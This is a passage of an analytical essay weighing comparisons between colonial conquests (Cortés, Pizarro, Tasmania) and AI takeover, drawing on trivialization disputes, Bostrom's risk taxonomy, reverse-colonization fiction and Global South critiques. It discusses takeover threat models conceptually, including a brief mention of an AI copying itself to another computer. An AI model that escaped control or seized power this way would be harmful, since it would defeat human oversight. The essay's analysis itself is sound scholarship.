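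In June 2026, the Axios article *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* quoted two members of First Nations in Canada. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation and a fellow at Queen's University, said that consulting Indigenous communities takes time, and that American companies fear falling behind Chinese ones if they stop to do it. He pointed out that some knowledge is deliberately private, and worried that chatbots increasingly shape how people understand their own culture and history. Brian Ritchie, a member of Chapleau Cree First Nation who founded the company kama.ai, said he had been to many summits with Indigenous leaders but had not seen Indigenous people involved in training AI. Julian Posada, who studies data work at Yale, complained in the same article that people always portray colonialism as over.

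Neither Sherbert nor Ritchie was answering a question about AI takeover, so it would be wrong to count them for or against the analogy. But Sherbert, like people worried about takeover, describes the problem of companies skipping precautions because they fear a rival. He and they may have more to discuss than the two debates suggest.

There are few direct statements from descendants of the colonized, which tempts other people to speak for them. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) applies theories of colonialism's lasting effects to AI research. Mohamed, Png and Isaac list "speaking for the oppressed", a phrase they take from a work by Pappas, among the pitfalls of such theories. They name two related dangers, which are grand stories of historical injustice and a division of the world into the powerful and the oppressed that oversimplifies people's actual lives. They also criticize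 early ethical guidelines for AI, such as the Asilomar principles, for addressing autonomous weapons and the safety of very advanced AI but failing to recognize that threats to peace and security are felt first in conflict zones in developing countries.

Their warning applies to both sides of this argument. A writer on AI who claims to know what the Mexica would tell us about superintelligence is speaking for the oppressed, and so is a critic who says Indigenous people find the comparison offensive without asking any. Whyte distrusts such help because in the nineteenth century the self-described "friends of the Indian" considered it their moral duty to support policies that broke up Indigenous land into private property.

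Anyone can report the fact that Truganini was not the last Aboriginal Tasmanian without claiming to speak for Aboriginal Tasmanians. Saying what they think of an analogy between AI and colonial conquest would require the authority to speak for them, and they probably do not all agree.

### When silence makes the argument false

People who use the analogy have two replies. The first is that a comparison picks out one similarity and cannot mention everyone involved, just as a historian who compares two plagues need not discuss the survivors' descendants. The second is that an AI catastrophe might leave no survivors. If everyone dies, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict in the title of their book, no one will be left to reclaim land or correct the story. On this view, the survival of Indigenous peoples shows only that conquest is too mild a comparison.

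The first reply is sound but limited. One can test whether an omission matters by restoring the missing fact and checking whether the argument still works. Kokotajlo's argument still works if the essay adds that millions of Peruvians are Indigenous today, because that fact doesn't make Pizarro's success a better or worse precedent for a small group taking power. The essay would be more complete with this fact, but none of its premises depends on leaving it out.

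The parable on the beach also passes if readers take from it only its lesson about unforeseen powers. It does not support the claim that everyone would die, since some of the Mexica survived, so the book has to establish that claim in other ways. The more that people who make the second reply insist that AI would leave no survivors, the less they can use the colonial cases as evidence of how such a conflict ends.

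*Precedents for the Unprecedented* fails the test because the history of the colonized and their descendants contradicts its claim about lost agency. Nahua elders won lawsuits in Spanish courts, and the Maya retook most of Yucatán. The essay could say instead that the weaker side usually loses most of its power for a very long time, which would still be an alarming prediction for humanity.

Leaving out the history after a conquest can lose useful information even when it doesn't weaken the argument. Someone who wants to know what people could still do after losing control to AI would learn more from the *altepetl* and the Menominee forest than from accounts of Cortés's horses. Why people survived matters as much as the fact that they did. In Restall's account, the Spaniards left towns to govern themselves largely because they needed what the towns produced. In Tasmania, the settlers wanted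 land for sheep and had convicts to do the work, so they had far less use for the people who already lived there.

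## When using an atrocity as a thought experiment trivializes it

A conquest analogy can be historically accurate, mention the living descendants of the conquered, and still face the objection that millions of deaths are the wrong material for an argument about computers. The usual charge is trivialization, which means treating a grave wrong as less serious than it was, or as mere material for another purpose. The most thorough arguments about trivialization come from disputes over the Holocaust, animal rights and colonialism. None of those disputes was about AI, and their arguments only partly apply to conquest analogies.

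The word "trivialize" combines three separate charges. One is diminishment, the charge that a comparison makes the past wrong look smaller. This would wrong survivors and descendants, because other people would take their injury less seriously. The charge holds only if the atrocity is much graver than what it is compared to, and if readers take the atrocity less seriously after seeing the comparison.

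A second objection is that the speaker uses the dead as material for a cause that was never theirs. This can be true even if the comparison is accurate and nobody's opinion of the atrocity changes. The objection assumes that the dead, or the people who mourn them, have some say over how others use their suffering, and that the speaker cares about the victims only for their rhetorical effect. The speaker could answer by showing real interest in the victims, by showing that the argument needs their case as evidence, or by getting the mourners' agreement.

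The third charge, ranking, is that the speaker puts a harm that may never happen above one that did. It depends on the future harm being too uncertain to come first, and on the ranking affecting where money and attention go. Nobody can now prevent the deaths of 1521, so the ranking would mostly wrong living people who have claims of their own. A defender can deny ranking the harms, or accept the ranking and argue that the future harm is likely and large enough to come first.

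### Prisoners and cattle

In March 2004 the German branch of the animal rights organization PETA planned a poster campaign, "The Holocaust on your plate," modeled on a similar one in the United States. The posters paired black-and-white photographs of concentration camp inmates with color photographs of farm animals. Emaciated prisoners appeared beside starving cattle under the words "walking skeletons," and human corpses beside slaughtered pigs under "final humiliation." According to one poster, 12 million people were killed in the Holocaust, and as many animals are killed for food in Europe every hour.

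The president and two vice-presidents of the Central Council of Jews in Germany asked a Berlin court to stop PETA's posters. All three had survived the Holocaust as children, and one had lost her family. The dispute lasted eight years, until the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in *Peta Deutschland v. Germany* (2012).

The earlier courts gave different reasons. The Berlin Regional Court accepted that PETA was expressing an opinion on a matter of public interest and did not mainly aim to degrade the victims. It banned the posters anyway, because PETA was confronting survivors with their own persecution for the sake of animal protection. The judges said it was not their task to settle the philosophical question of whether animal suffering can compare with human suffering. But the charge that the posters diminished the victims' suffering depends on that question. If animals are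 equal fellow creatures, as PETA argued, the comparison does not make anyone's suffering look smaller than it was.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court doubted in 2009 that PETA's posters violated anyone's human dignity. It reasoned that reproducing photographs of people degraded by their torturers did not necessarily degrade them again. The court let the ban stand because it found it acceptable to conclude that the campaign made the victims' fate banal and so injured Jews living in Germany, which is an objection to diminishing suffering. When the European Court of Human Rights summarized the German rulings, it put more weight on the "instrumentalisation" of the survivors' suffering, which is an objection to using it. It found unanimously that Germany had not violated PETA's freedom of expression, citing Germany's history, the limited penalty (a civil order against seven posters) and PETA's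 failure to show that it had no other way to get attention.

Austria's Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in 2006, after PETA exhibited the same posters in Vienna. It thought the posters did good by reviving the memory of the Nazi genocide, while the other country's judges thought they made people take the Holocaust less seriously. As the European judgment summarizes them, neither country's courts relied on evidence about people who had seen the posters.

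Two of the European judges, Boštjan Zupančič and Dean Spielmann, agreed with the outcome but disliked the emphasis on German history because it implied that the posters might be acceptable elsewhere. Citing Immanuel Kant's principle that every human being is an end in himself, they wrote that PETA had made the prisoners "an instrument for the advancement of animal rights." They also asked readers to imagine the reverse comparison, in which someone likens prisoners behind barbed wire to pigs behind bars. PETA meant to raise the animals' status, but the picture alone could as easily degrade the prisoners.

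The argument from Kant needs some limit, because teachers and museums also show photographs of victims to influence the living. On the usual reading, Kant forbids treating people *merely* as a means. A museum that shows a photograph of a prisoner normally wants visitors to learn what happened to that prisoner. PETA used photographs of prisoners on its posters because the prisoners looked like livestock.

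The legal commentator Rosalind English complained in *Peta Deutschland v Germany* (2012) that referring to concentration camps had apparently become "an offence on a par with holocaust denial" in certain contexts. This overstates the ruling, because denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany, and PETA only had to keep seven posters out of public view. But a legal ban is a strong response to bad taste, and someone can think the posters wronged the survivors without wanting a court to stop them.

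### The museum and the scholars

On June 17, 2019, the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called the migrant detention camps on the Mexican border "concentration camps" and used the phrase "Never Again." Two days later, seven Holocaust museums objected in a joint statement, *Why Holocaust Analogies Are Dangerous* (Holocaust Museum Houston, 2019). On June 24, the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, which had not signed the statement, said it "unequivocally rejects efforts to create analogies between the Holocaust and other events," past or present.

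That spring, Edna Friedberg, a historian at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, had given the reasons in the museum's *Why Holocaust Analogies Are Dangerous* (2019). She pointed out that many survivors are still alive and that their memories are not "abstract tragedies on call to win an argument or an election." Her examples included "the Holocaust on your plate." She was mostly objecting to the use of the Holocaust for other purposes, but she also described how it can be trivialized by losing its detail, even when people still treat it as an enormous crime. When people reduce the Holocaust to a tale of good and evil, she argued, they lose sight of the ordinary choices that made it possible. She objected to careless analogies, but granted that everyone uses analogies to get through life.

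The museum's statement made no exception for careful analogies. Scholars of the Holocaust and other subjects protested in *An Open Letter to the Director of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum*, which The New York Review of Books published. Jewish Ledger (2019) gives the number of signatories as more than 140 in one place and some 375 in another. The scholars wrote that a complete ban on analogies "makes learning from the past almost impossible." They argued that Holocaust education exists largely to alert people to dangerous developments, which nobody can do without pointing to similarities. They acknowledged that public debate is full of distorted references to the Holocaust.

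The museum's own work supports the scholars. In the same issue of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's magazine, Naomi Kikoler, who worked on genocide prevention there, described how the Burmese authorities had razed the villages of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. She compared this with the Holocaust, which showed that people who commit atrocities often try to deny them. A columnist for Religion News Service noted in *Thou shalt not compare historical horrors?* (2019) that the museum's gift shop sells books about other genocides. The columnist favored a partial moratorium on facile comparisons, but asked what the museum would tell people who ask why they should learn about the Holocaust once the last survivor has died.

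The quarrel was partly over whether anyone had drawn a Holocaust analogy at all. The museum disowned a statement by Becky Erbelding, a staff historian. According to St. Louis Jewish Light's *US Holocaust Museum reiterates its rejection of analogies with the Holocaust*, she had approved of the term "concentration camps" but said explicitly that the border camps were not like the ones the Nazis ran. She called Holocaust analogies "lazy, distracting, insensitive, and incorrect."

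The scholars are right that a total ban is too broad, and a ban on all conquest analogies would be too broad for the same reason. But they were defending careful comparison, so their letter doesn't justify careless comparison. Kokotajlo's later reading and his argument with Lukeš were much closer to the kind of comparison the scholars defended than his original essay was.

### Does remembering one wrong crowd out another?

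In *Multidirectional Memory* (2009), the literary scholar Michael Rothberg had already argued that remembering one atrocity has often helped people to remember another. He questioned a common assumption behind such disputes, which he calls competitive memory. On this view, public memory has fixed room, so attention to slavery or colonialism must come at the expense of the Holocaust, or the other way around. The Black American scholar W. E. B. Du Bois visited the ruins of the Warsaw ghetto in 1949 and later wrote that the visit had widened his understanding of racism in the United States. In France, the torture and internment of Algerians during their war of independence helped bring memories of the Nazi camps into public discussion.

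Rothberg defends only some comparisons. In later work he distinguishes comparisons that equate two histories from those that keep their differences in view, and comparisons made in solidarity from those made to compete over who suffered more. PETA's posters are hard to defend under the first distinction, since they put the prisoners and the animals on the same level.

His argument supports conquest analogies less than it might seem to. Each of his cases involves two groups of people who really suffered, and the memory of each could benefit from the other, whereas an AI takeover has no victims yet. The conquest of Mexico can make a warning about AI sound more serious, but it is harder to see how the warning helps the memory of the Mexica. It may help a little by leading some readers to Restall or Thornton, where they will learn more about the conquest, but not if readers remember only that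 some Aztecs on a beach had never seen a gun.

### A word with a debt attached

In *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (2012), Eve Tuck, an Indigenous scholar, and K. Wayne Yang object to how educators spoke of decolonizing schools or students' thinking, often without mentioning Indigenous peoples. They argue that decolonization means returning Indigenous land and life, and that it is not "a swappable term for other things we want to do." Someone who calls a new reading list decolonization can feel that they have made amends when nobody has given back any land. Tuck and Yang call such evasions "settler moves to innocence."

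One of these moves is to describe many kinds of oppression as colonization. Tuck and Yang grant that "we are all colonized" may be true, but they think it implies that none of us are settlers.

Stories that sympathize with Native people can serve the same purpose. James Fenimore Cooper published his frontier novels, including *The Last of the Mohicans*, between 1823 and 1841. During the 1830s the United States drove some 46,000 Native Americans from their homelands and opened 25 million acres to settlers. In the novels, which are set earlier, the Mohicans die out and a white hero adopted by their chief takes their place. Tuck and Yang also cite Sara Ahmed's criticism of the film *Dances with Wolves*, in which a soldier learns to respect the Sioux. Ahmed writes that the Sioux "remain the mechanism for his transformation."

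Only some of this applies to AI. Kokotajlo is writing about the actual conquest of Peru, and no reader would think his essay had returned any land. The complaint about the word applies more directly to people who propose to decolonize AI research. Ahmed's criticism fits the parable on the beach fairly well, because the warrior who scoffs at the magic stick is there so that modern readers can learn from his mistake.

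Adding a sentence of respect for Indigenous peoples would not answer the objection for Tuck and Yang, who count "tacking on a gesture towards Indigenous people" without addressing sovereignty or rights as another evasion. But if every writer who mentions colonization had to address the return of land, most comparative history would fail too. The demand is more reasonable for people who say they are decolonizing something, which the writers who warn about AI takeover have not said.

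### What "endurable" means

The ranking charge has its main source in a paper that has nothing to do with conquistadors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly each of them would suffer. A population can recover from an endurable risk or find ways to cope with it. A terminal risk kills its targets or cripples them irreversibly. Bostrom gives an example for each combination:

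| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

The grid classifies risks by scope and severity and leaves out a third dimension, probability. Only a risk that is both global and terminal counts as existential, so the worst events in recorded history do not qualify. A Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for ten years and then fell would be classed as global but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

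In "Endgame Philosophy," the opening chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods (2021) call this scheme callous and say it reveals "a colonialist attitude that downplays the history of genocides and Indigenous suffering." They think it comes dangerously close to excusing the suffering of oppressed peoples on the grounds that something called humanity survived. Following the political theorist Hannah Arendt, they also argue that genocide threatens the whole species, because people who commit it try to remove certain ways of being human forever. They think this fits Bostrom's own definition of an existential risk as one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.

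One could reply that classifying catastrophes by scope does not judge how bad they were. An epidemiologist who distinguishes an epidemic from a pandemic is not saying that people who die in an epidemic matter less. Bostrom says that calling a global risk endurable does not mean it is "acceptable or not very serious," a disclaimer that Schuster and Woods do not quote. He also puts genocide, the annihilation of a people, in the same terminal column as the destruction of humanity, and adds that several Indian nations were annihilated. In his scheme, the two differ in how many people they affect. Someone who uses conquest to illustrate an AI takeover could therefore say that the comparison treats the two as equally final for the people involved.

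The argument from Arendt is weaker than the complaint about callousness. Under Bostrom's definition, a genocidal regime would count as an existential catastrophe if it controlled the world permanently, but not if it fell after ten years, however many people it had killed. Schuster and Woods would have to show that the loss of one people permanently and drastically reduces what humanity as a whole can become. That may be true, but they assert it more than they argue for it.

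But the reply about scope does not cover Bostrom's claim about how much harm past disasters did. After listing wars and epidemics that include both world wars, the black plague and AIDS, he calls even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life." He acknowledges that they were tragic for the people immediately affected, but claims that they did not significantly change the total amount of human suffering or happiness. This may be true if the total includes everyone who has ever lived, but Bostrom gives no figures for it, and almost any atrocity will look small beside a large enough total.

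Schuster and Woods find the same habit in a 2013 essay, where Bostrom remarks that the Holocaust and both world wars "scarcely register" on a graph of world population. They concede that he is not denying anyone's suffering. Which events stand out also depends on the region and period the graph covers. The population collapse would be obvious on a graph of the Americas alone between 1492 and 1650.

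Schuster and Woods's best complaint may be that existential risk researchers ignore existing work on how genocides happen and how people have prevented them. Bostrom had pointed out that a research database listed 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods made a similar search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. Classifying risks by scope doesn't require anyone to ignore the work on genocide, and someone who thinks AI could treat humanity as conquerors treated the conquered has good reason to read it.

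The classification also guides decisions. Bostrom's 2002 paper ends with a rule of thumb, to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. People who use that rule to choose what to work on are ranking harms. Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, complains that scholars of existential risk would rather think about AI dangers than about calamities for which there is plenty of evidence. The reply about scope doesn't answer that complaint. A defender has to argue that an AI catastrophe is probable and preventable enough to deserve the effort, and people who disagree about that will disagree about the ranking. But researchers who follow Bostrom's rule would have the same priorities if every conquest analogy disappeared from the literature.

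### The charges against the AI texts

The moral warning works only if readers think the conquest was terrible, so a writer who made it look minor would weaken the warning. An AI takeover would also be at least as grave as the conquest of Mexico, since it would kill or subdue everyone. The usual complaint about Holocaust analogies is that the speaker borrows the gravity of a great crime for something much smaller. That complaint applies here only if the takeover is a fantasy. Whether readers feel that the comparison puts real deaths beside science fiction therefore depends on how likely they think a takeover is. PETA and its opponents disagreed in much the same way about how much animal suffering matters.

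When the conquest is used as evidence that takeover is feasible, its horror is irrelevant to the argument. Kokotajlo's argument would work just as well if the conquistadors had been kind. A writer can therefore easily treat the war as a strategy puzzle, listing handicaps and counting mistakes, even after saying, as Kokotajlo does, that winning was not the same as doing good. The people who died can then become just a measure of the victory. Discussing strategy does not in itself trivialize a war, and military historians do it routinely. Townsend discusses it too, but keeps asking what the people in the war feared and wanted.

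*Precedents for the Unprecedented* clearly presents both the colonization of Australia and invasive rabbits as disasters. The two European judges' worry about the direction of a comparison still applies, because listing the dispossession of Aboriginal people beside damage to grassland could trivialize the dispossession instead of making the damage to grassland seem more serious.

One way to assess the charge of use is to ask whether an invented example would work as well. Kokotajlo needs a real case, because an imaginary conquest is no evidence that a real one can succeed. An invented example would probably work for the parable on the beach, since the same book makes a similar point with a portal to the year 2025, which involves no one's ancestors. Yudkowsky and Soares may have chosen the Aztecs because a real defeat is more vivid, and PETA could have said the same about its photographs.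 The parable is much milder than PETA's posters, though, because it displays nobody's suffering and no survivor of 1521 is alive to see it.

The charge of trivialization is weaker when the conquest happened five centuries ago, but it may still hold. In 1979 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Jews born after the Nazi period could sue over Holocaust denial in their own right. German courts have tied that right to the particular obligation that others in Germany owe to Jews living there, so the ruling creates no general rule about the descendants of conquered peoples. But it shows that a legal system can recognize an injury to people who were born after the crime.

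### When the critics make the comparison

People who are skeptical of warnings about AI takeover often make their own colonial comparison, between the AI industry and European empires. In a 2022 MIT Technology Review article, whose opening MediaWell reproduces, the journalist Karen Hao reported that a growing number of scholars saw AI repeating the patterns of colonial history, in which Europeans violently captured land, extracted resources and exploited people. But she added that it "would diminish the depth of past traumas" to say that the industry is repeating this violence today. In her view, the industry enriches the powerful at the expense of the poor by other means, which she called more insidious.

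Hao raises the charge of diminishment against a comparison she largely supports. Her article acknowledges the differences between the two cases, as Rothberg recommends. The charge is more damaging to critics of the AI industry than to people who warn of an AI takeover, because a takeover would be as bad as conquest, whereas underpaying workers or taking data without permission is wrong but much less serious than the invasion of Mexico. The Axios headline about "a new era of colonialism" left out Hao's qualification.

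## Who is imagined as the next victim

The parable on the beach puts its readers in the position of the people who are about to lose. For a Nahua reader this is family history, but many people who read about AI takeover live in countries that conquered others, or that settlers founded on conquered land. For them, the exercise resembles an older kind of story, the reverse colonization narrative, in which members of a colonizing society imagine being colonized themselves. Critics object that such stories let the conquerors' heirs play the victim and draw attention away from the people who were conquered.

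### Martians in Surrey

In H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Martians land in the English countryside and drive the people of London from their homes with heat rays and poisonous smoke. In the first chapter, the narrator says that before readers judge the Martians too harshly, they should remember what humans have done to the bison and the dodo, and to other humans. His human example is the Tasmanians, whom Wells wrongly believed extinct. The narrator asks whether his readers are "such apostles of mercy" that they can complain when Martians behave the same way.

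In *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells gives the Martians the military advantage and indifference of the British Empire, and makes the empire's own public suffer the results. He also reverses the role of disease. Germs that the English can tolerate kill the Martians, whereas in the Americas the invaders brought germs that killed many of the people they invaded.

It is less clear whom Wells wants readers to pity. After two weeks of hiding from the Martians, the narrator hopes the war has taught people "pity for those witless souls that suffer our dominion," but he means animals. No Tasmanian appears as a character in the novel, and Wells writes that the Tasmanians died out "in spite of their human likeness," as if they only resembled humans. Still, English readers in 1898 who took his question about mercy seriously had to consider the empire, at least briefly, from the viewpoint of the people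 it ruled.

The literary scholar Stephen Arata described the pattern in "The Occidental Tourist" (1990), an article about late Victorian fiction. His main example is Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, in which a count from the edge of Europe studies English books and customs, buys property in London and starts turning the English into creatures like himself. Arata compares the count with British travelers and scholars who studied the East. He finds behind such stories both a fear that Britain was declining and would fall to more vigorous peoples, and guilt, because the invader does to Britain what Britain had done abroad. Arata thinks these stories could have been powerful criticisms of empire but usually were not.

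John Rieder's *Colonialism and the Emergence of Science Fiction* (2008) connects early science fiction with the colonial habit of treating other peoples as if they lived in Europe's past. Wells's Martians, with their huge brains and their machines, are as far ahead of the English as the English thought they were ahead of the Tasmanians. This insults the English but still ranks peoples by how advanced they are. Some arguments about superintelligence use the same ranking, with squirrels at the bottom. A conquest analogy repeats the colonial insult to the Mexica if it ranks them below the Spaniards in order to rank everyone below AI. Kokotajlo avoids this by attributing the Spaniards' skill to experience.

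In *Reverse Colonization* (2021), David Higgins argues that some of these stories can help people in powerful countries see what empire does, while others can lead privileged people to think of themselves as oppressed rebels. He finds this imagined victimhood among white supremacists and anti-feminists who describe white men as a colonized people. Warnings about AI takeover differ because they describe everyone as a victim and don't blame any group of people for being foreign. But Higgins shows that someone can identify with the colonized for years without taking any interest in people whose ancestors Europeans colonized.

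In *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950), Aimé Césaire, a poet and politician from the French colony of Martinique, argued that Europeans found Hitler's humiliation of white people harder to forgive than the crime itself. Hitler, he wrote, had used on Europeans the methods that colonial powers had reserved for Algerians, Indians and Africans. This is unfair to the Europeans who had condemned colonial massacres since Las Casas, but it is hard to dismiss as a claim about which crimes shocked Europe most.

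None of these arguments was made in response to warnings about AI takeover. A critic who applied Césaire's argument to those warnings would ask why losing control of one's own society became the worst thing imaginable only when it might happen in London and California.

### Ali's "White Crisis"

Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, makes a similar argument about AI itself in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which responds to the religion scholar Robert Geraci. Geraci used the name "Apocalyptic AI" for popular books in which researchers promise that intelligent machines will create a paradise, and that people will eventually have to upload their minds into machines to survive. He traced these promises to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Ali thinks Geraci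 left out race, and asks who is included in the "our" of a phrase like "our traditionally religious concerns."

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "The world" whose end people fear is a particular world order. It formed after Columbus's voyage of 1492, with the West at the center and everyone else at the edge.
2. This order is prone to "White Crisis," in which nonwhite people increasingly challenge white dominance and white people become anxious. Ali's examples of books that express it include Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920) and Douglas Murray's *The Strange Death of Europe* (2017).
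3. The people who write about apocalyptic AI are overwhelmingly white, male and Western.
4. They have inherited a Christian tradition of treating outsiders as agents of the apocalypse. The twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore thought the Muslim ruler Saladin was a figure of the Antichrist. Columbus shared Joachim's views and saw himself as a messianic figure who would free Jerusalem.
5. Europeans used to rank themselves as human and others as subhuman. Now that more people reject this ranking, a new one places an enhanced, "transhuman" European above people who are merely human.
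6. Talk of existential risk from AI therefore helps to preserve white dominance while others are challenging it.

Ali says the strategy may be "merely rhetorical," and that White Crisis contributes to the project of transcending humanity but is not its only cause. These qualifications make his argument more believable but much harder to test, because almost any pattern of fear is consistent with White Crisis contributing some unknown amount.

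The article gives little evidence for the third step. Ali says that demographic facts can prove it, but he gives no numbers and refers readers to other works. He does describe a 2017 issue of *Wired* about the end of the world, with a photograph of six "guardians" who would supposedly save everyone, all of them white Europeans. He may well be right about the community, but a magazine photograph doesn't establish it. The fifth step fits people who hope to merge with machines better than people who want to stop companies from building superintelligence, since a halt wouldn't obviously place anyone above anyone else.

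Ali's article doesn't discuss conquest analogies, and his theory fits them badly. In a White Crisis, white people feel threatened by nonwhite people. In a conquest analogy, the threat comes from Spanish, Portuguese or British invaders, and the reader is supposed to side with the Mexica, the Incas or Aboriginal Australians. Someone anxious about losing white dominance would have little reason to cast Cortés as the danger. Guilt, which Arata found in the Victorian novels, is a more plausible motive. Ali could answer that the white supremacists Higgins describes also cast themselves as the colonized. But they do so to complain about other groups of people, and writers who warn of AI takeover are not making that complaint.

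### Intelligence as a title to rule

In "Intelligence: a history" (*Aeon*, 2017), the philosopher Stephen Cave argues that Western thinkers have long treated intelligence as grounds for ruling others. Plato wanted philosophers to govern, and Aristotle believed that some people were natural slaves because they could not reason well enough to direct themselves. Colonizers later justified their rule by claiming that the colonized were less intelligent, and in the twentieth century intelligence tests helped justify forced sterilization. Cave concludes that people raised on this idea naturally expect a smarter machine to dominate them. He suggests this could explain why Western white men are especially prone to fear rogue AI, since they have the most to lose, while other groups are still dealing with human beings who consider themselves superior.

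Cave's history may explain why the step from "more intelligent" to "in charge" seems so obvious to many readers, but an AI could take over without a theory of its right to do so. Kokotajlo's argument is about the ability to rule, so it doesn't depend on Aristotle's view that the more intelligent should govern.

But Cave's essay does weaken the argument of anyone who cites the conquest as a victory of greater intelligence over less. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Mexica, so their victory is very weak evidence of what a mind far better than a human one could do. Someone who wants to show that superior intelligence leads to domination needs a different example. Comparisons with animals may have other faults, but they at least involve a difference in intelligence.

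Cave and Kanta Dihal's "The Whiteness of AI" (2020) examines humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock images and films, and finds that intelligent machines usually look or sound white. They argue that people in a white-dominated culture associate intelligence, professionalism and power with whiteness, and that a future in which white machines serve white people leaves out everyone else. This criticism of images and design doesn't bear on whether Cortés is a fair precedent for AI takeover, but it suggests asking whether anyone outside North America and Europe takes any action in a takeover scenario before the end.

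### A fear with a bad history

Fear of AI takeover could have grown out of imperial guilt, racial anxiety or science fiction and still be justified. A burglar may fear burglars because he knows what he has done to other people's houses, and still have good reason to lock his door. Whether the fear of AI is justified depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them.

Ali writes that the way to judge whether apocalyptic AI is possible or plausible is political, "and not philosophical, theological, or scientific." That cannot be right about the central question. Politics greatly affects who builds AI systems and who would suffer if they went wrong, but whether a system can copy itself to another computer depends on the system and the computer.

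The origin of a fear matters when people cite the fear as evidence. If someone argues that AI must be dangerous because so many people find the idea of takeover compelling, it is reasonable to reply that people in their culture have been retelling that story since 1898. The origin of a lack of fear matters too, because people whose ancestors were never conquered may find it too easy to believe that nothing similar could happen to them.

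The word "humanity" also includes the descendants of the colonized. A global takeover would affect the Quechua speakers of the Andes and the Menominee as well as the people of London, and a safeguard that prevented it would protect them too. This answers the charge that existential risk from AI threatens only Western publics, but not Whyte's complaint that talk of a universal disaster can hide what some peoples have already lost.

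The reversal can also teach sympathy. Wells asked English readers to think about Tasmania. Zabel started with a novel about the Aztecs and went on to the history of the Māori and Aboriginal Australians. She is only one reader, and a curious one, but her notes show that imagining oneself on the weaker side can lead to an interest in the people who were actually colonized.

### The catastrophe that already has victims

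Critics can accept all of this and still object that attention and money go to whoever is imagined as the victim. Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale argue along these lines in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They complain that researchers in rich countries set the agenda and usually picture existential risk as a single blow, like an asteroid. They argue that the harm also depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are. A shock that a rich country can absorb might devastate a country that colonial rule left with weak institutions.

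Critics describe three dangers to the global South. Countries in the North develop autonomous weapons and use them mostly in the South, and in 2021 a United Nations panel reported such weapons in Libya. Automation may take away work that companies had moved to poorer countries. In Philippine call centers, for example, chatbot use was under 10 percent before the Covid pandemic and was expected to reach 35 percent by the end of 2021, according to press reports. Mining for AI hardware and dumping the electronic waste also do the most damage in the South.

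Singh and Vale say these risks are equal in "magnitude and moral significance" to those existential risk researchers predict, but they don't show this. Losing a call center job can ruin a family, but it isn't comparable to everyone dying, and they don't estimate how many people the three dangers could kill. Their argument about vulnerability is better, and suggests that even a global AI catastrophe would probably not strike everyone equally or at the same time, which a story about "humanity" tends to leave out.

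Singh and Vale don't mention Cortés or any other past conqueror. But they point out that Bostrom measures what humanity could lose partly by its ability to colonize other planets, and they read this as losing the chance to keep accumulating capital. They also borrow his category of "flawed realization," in which humanity reaches its full technological powers in a way that is dismally and permanently flawed. They argue that this should include a future in which people avoid a hostile superintelligence but leave vulnerable populations in widespread misery. Bostrom requires the flaw to be permanent, so they would have to show that the misery could never end.

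In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues that warnings about superintelligence shift attention from present injustices to hypothetical ones, and that the people who warn most loudly are often building the technology. He describes how donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good per dollar, funded AI safety research and helped people who shared their priorities into government. Meanwhile, hundreds of thousands of content moderators, mostly in the Global South, look at images of child abuse and other violence so that AI systems can learn to filter them. As an alternative, he points to Indigenous organizations such as Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand, which treat data as a collective resource and require collective consent for its use.

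O'Sullivan also writes that superintelligence "has colonized our collective imagination," the kind of loose metaphor that Tuck and Yang object to.

O'Sullivan's evidence about attention is mixed. One of his main examples is the American executive order that imposed its strictest duties on developers of the most powerful future models, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. He grants that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms and that only part of it deals with the largest models. He gives no figures comparing what governments and donors spend on present harms and on future risks. He also doesn't show that the moderators would be better paid if nobody worried about superintelligence, since companies had reasons to keep their wages low anyway. But his complaint about whose experience counts doesn't depend on spending totals, because the moderators know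 a good deal about what AI systems already do to people and discussions of how to make AI safe seldom include them.

### Who is afraid

If fear of AI catastrophe comes from a colonizer's bad conscience, or from white anxiety, it should be mainly Western. The most direct evidence is a poll of more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, which Public First conducted for Politico on September 13–15, 2026. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a report in Ukrainian, states that between 55 and 65 percent of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12 percent thought it almost certainly would. Between 22 and 33 percent thought the risk was very low or nonexistent. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the same poll, describes the fear as a panic that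 began in Silicon Valley and spread through the West.

The poll covered only the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, so it cannot show whether the fear is mainly Western. The last four once had overseas empires, and settlers founded the first two on Indigenous land.

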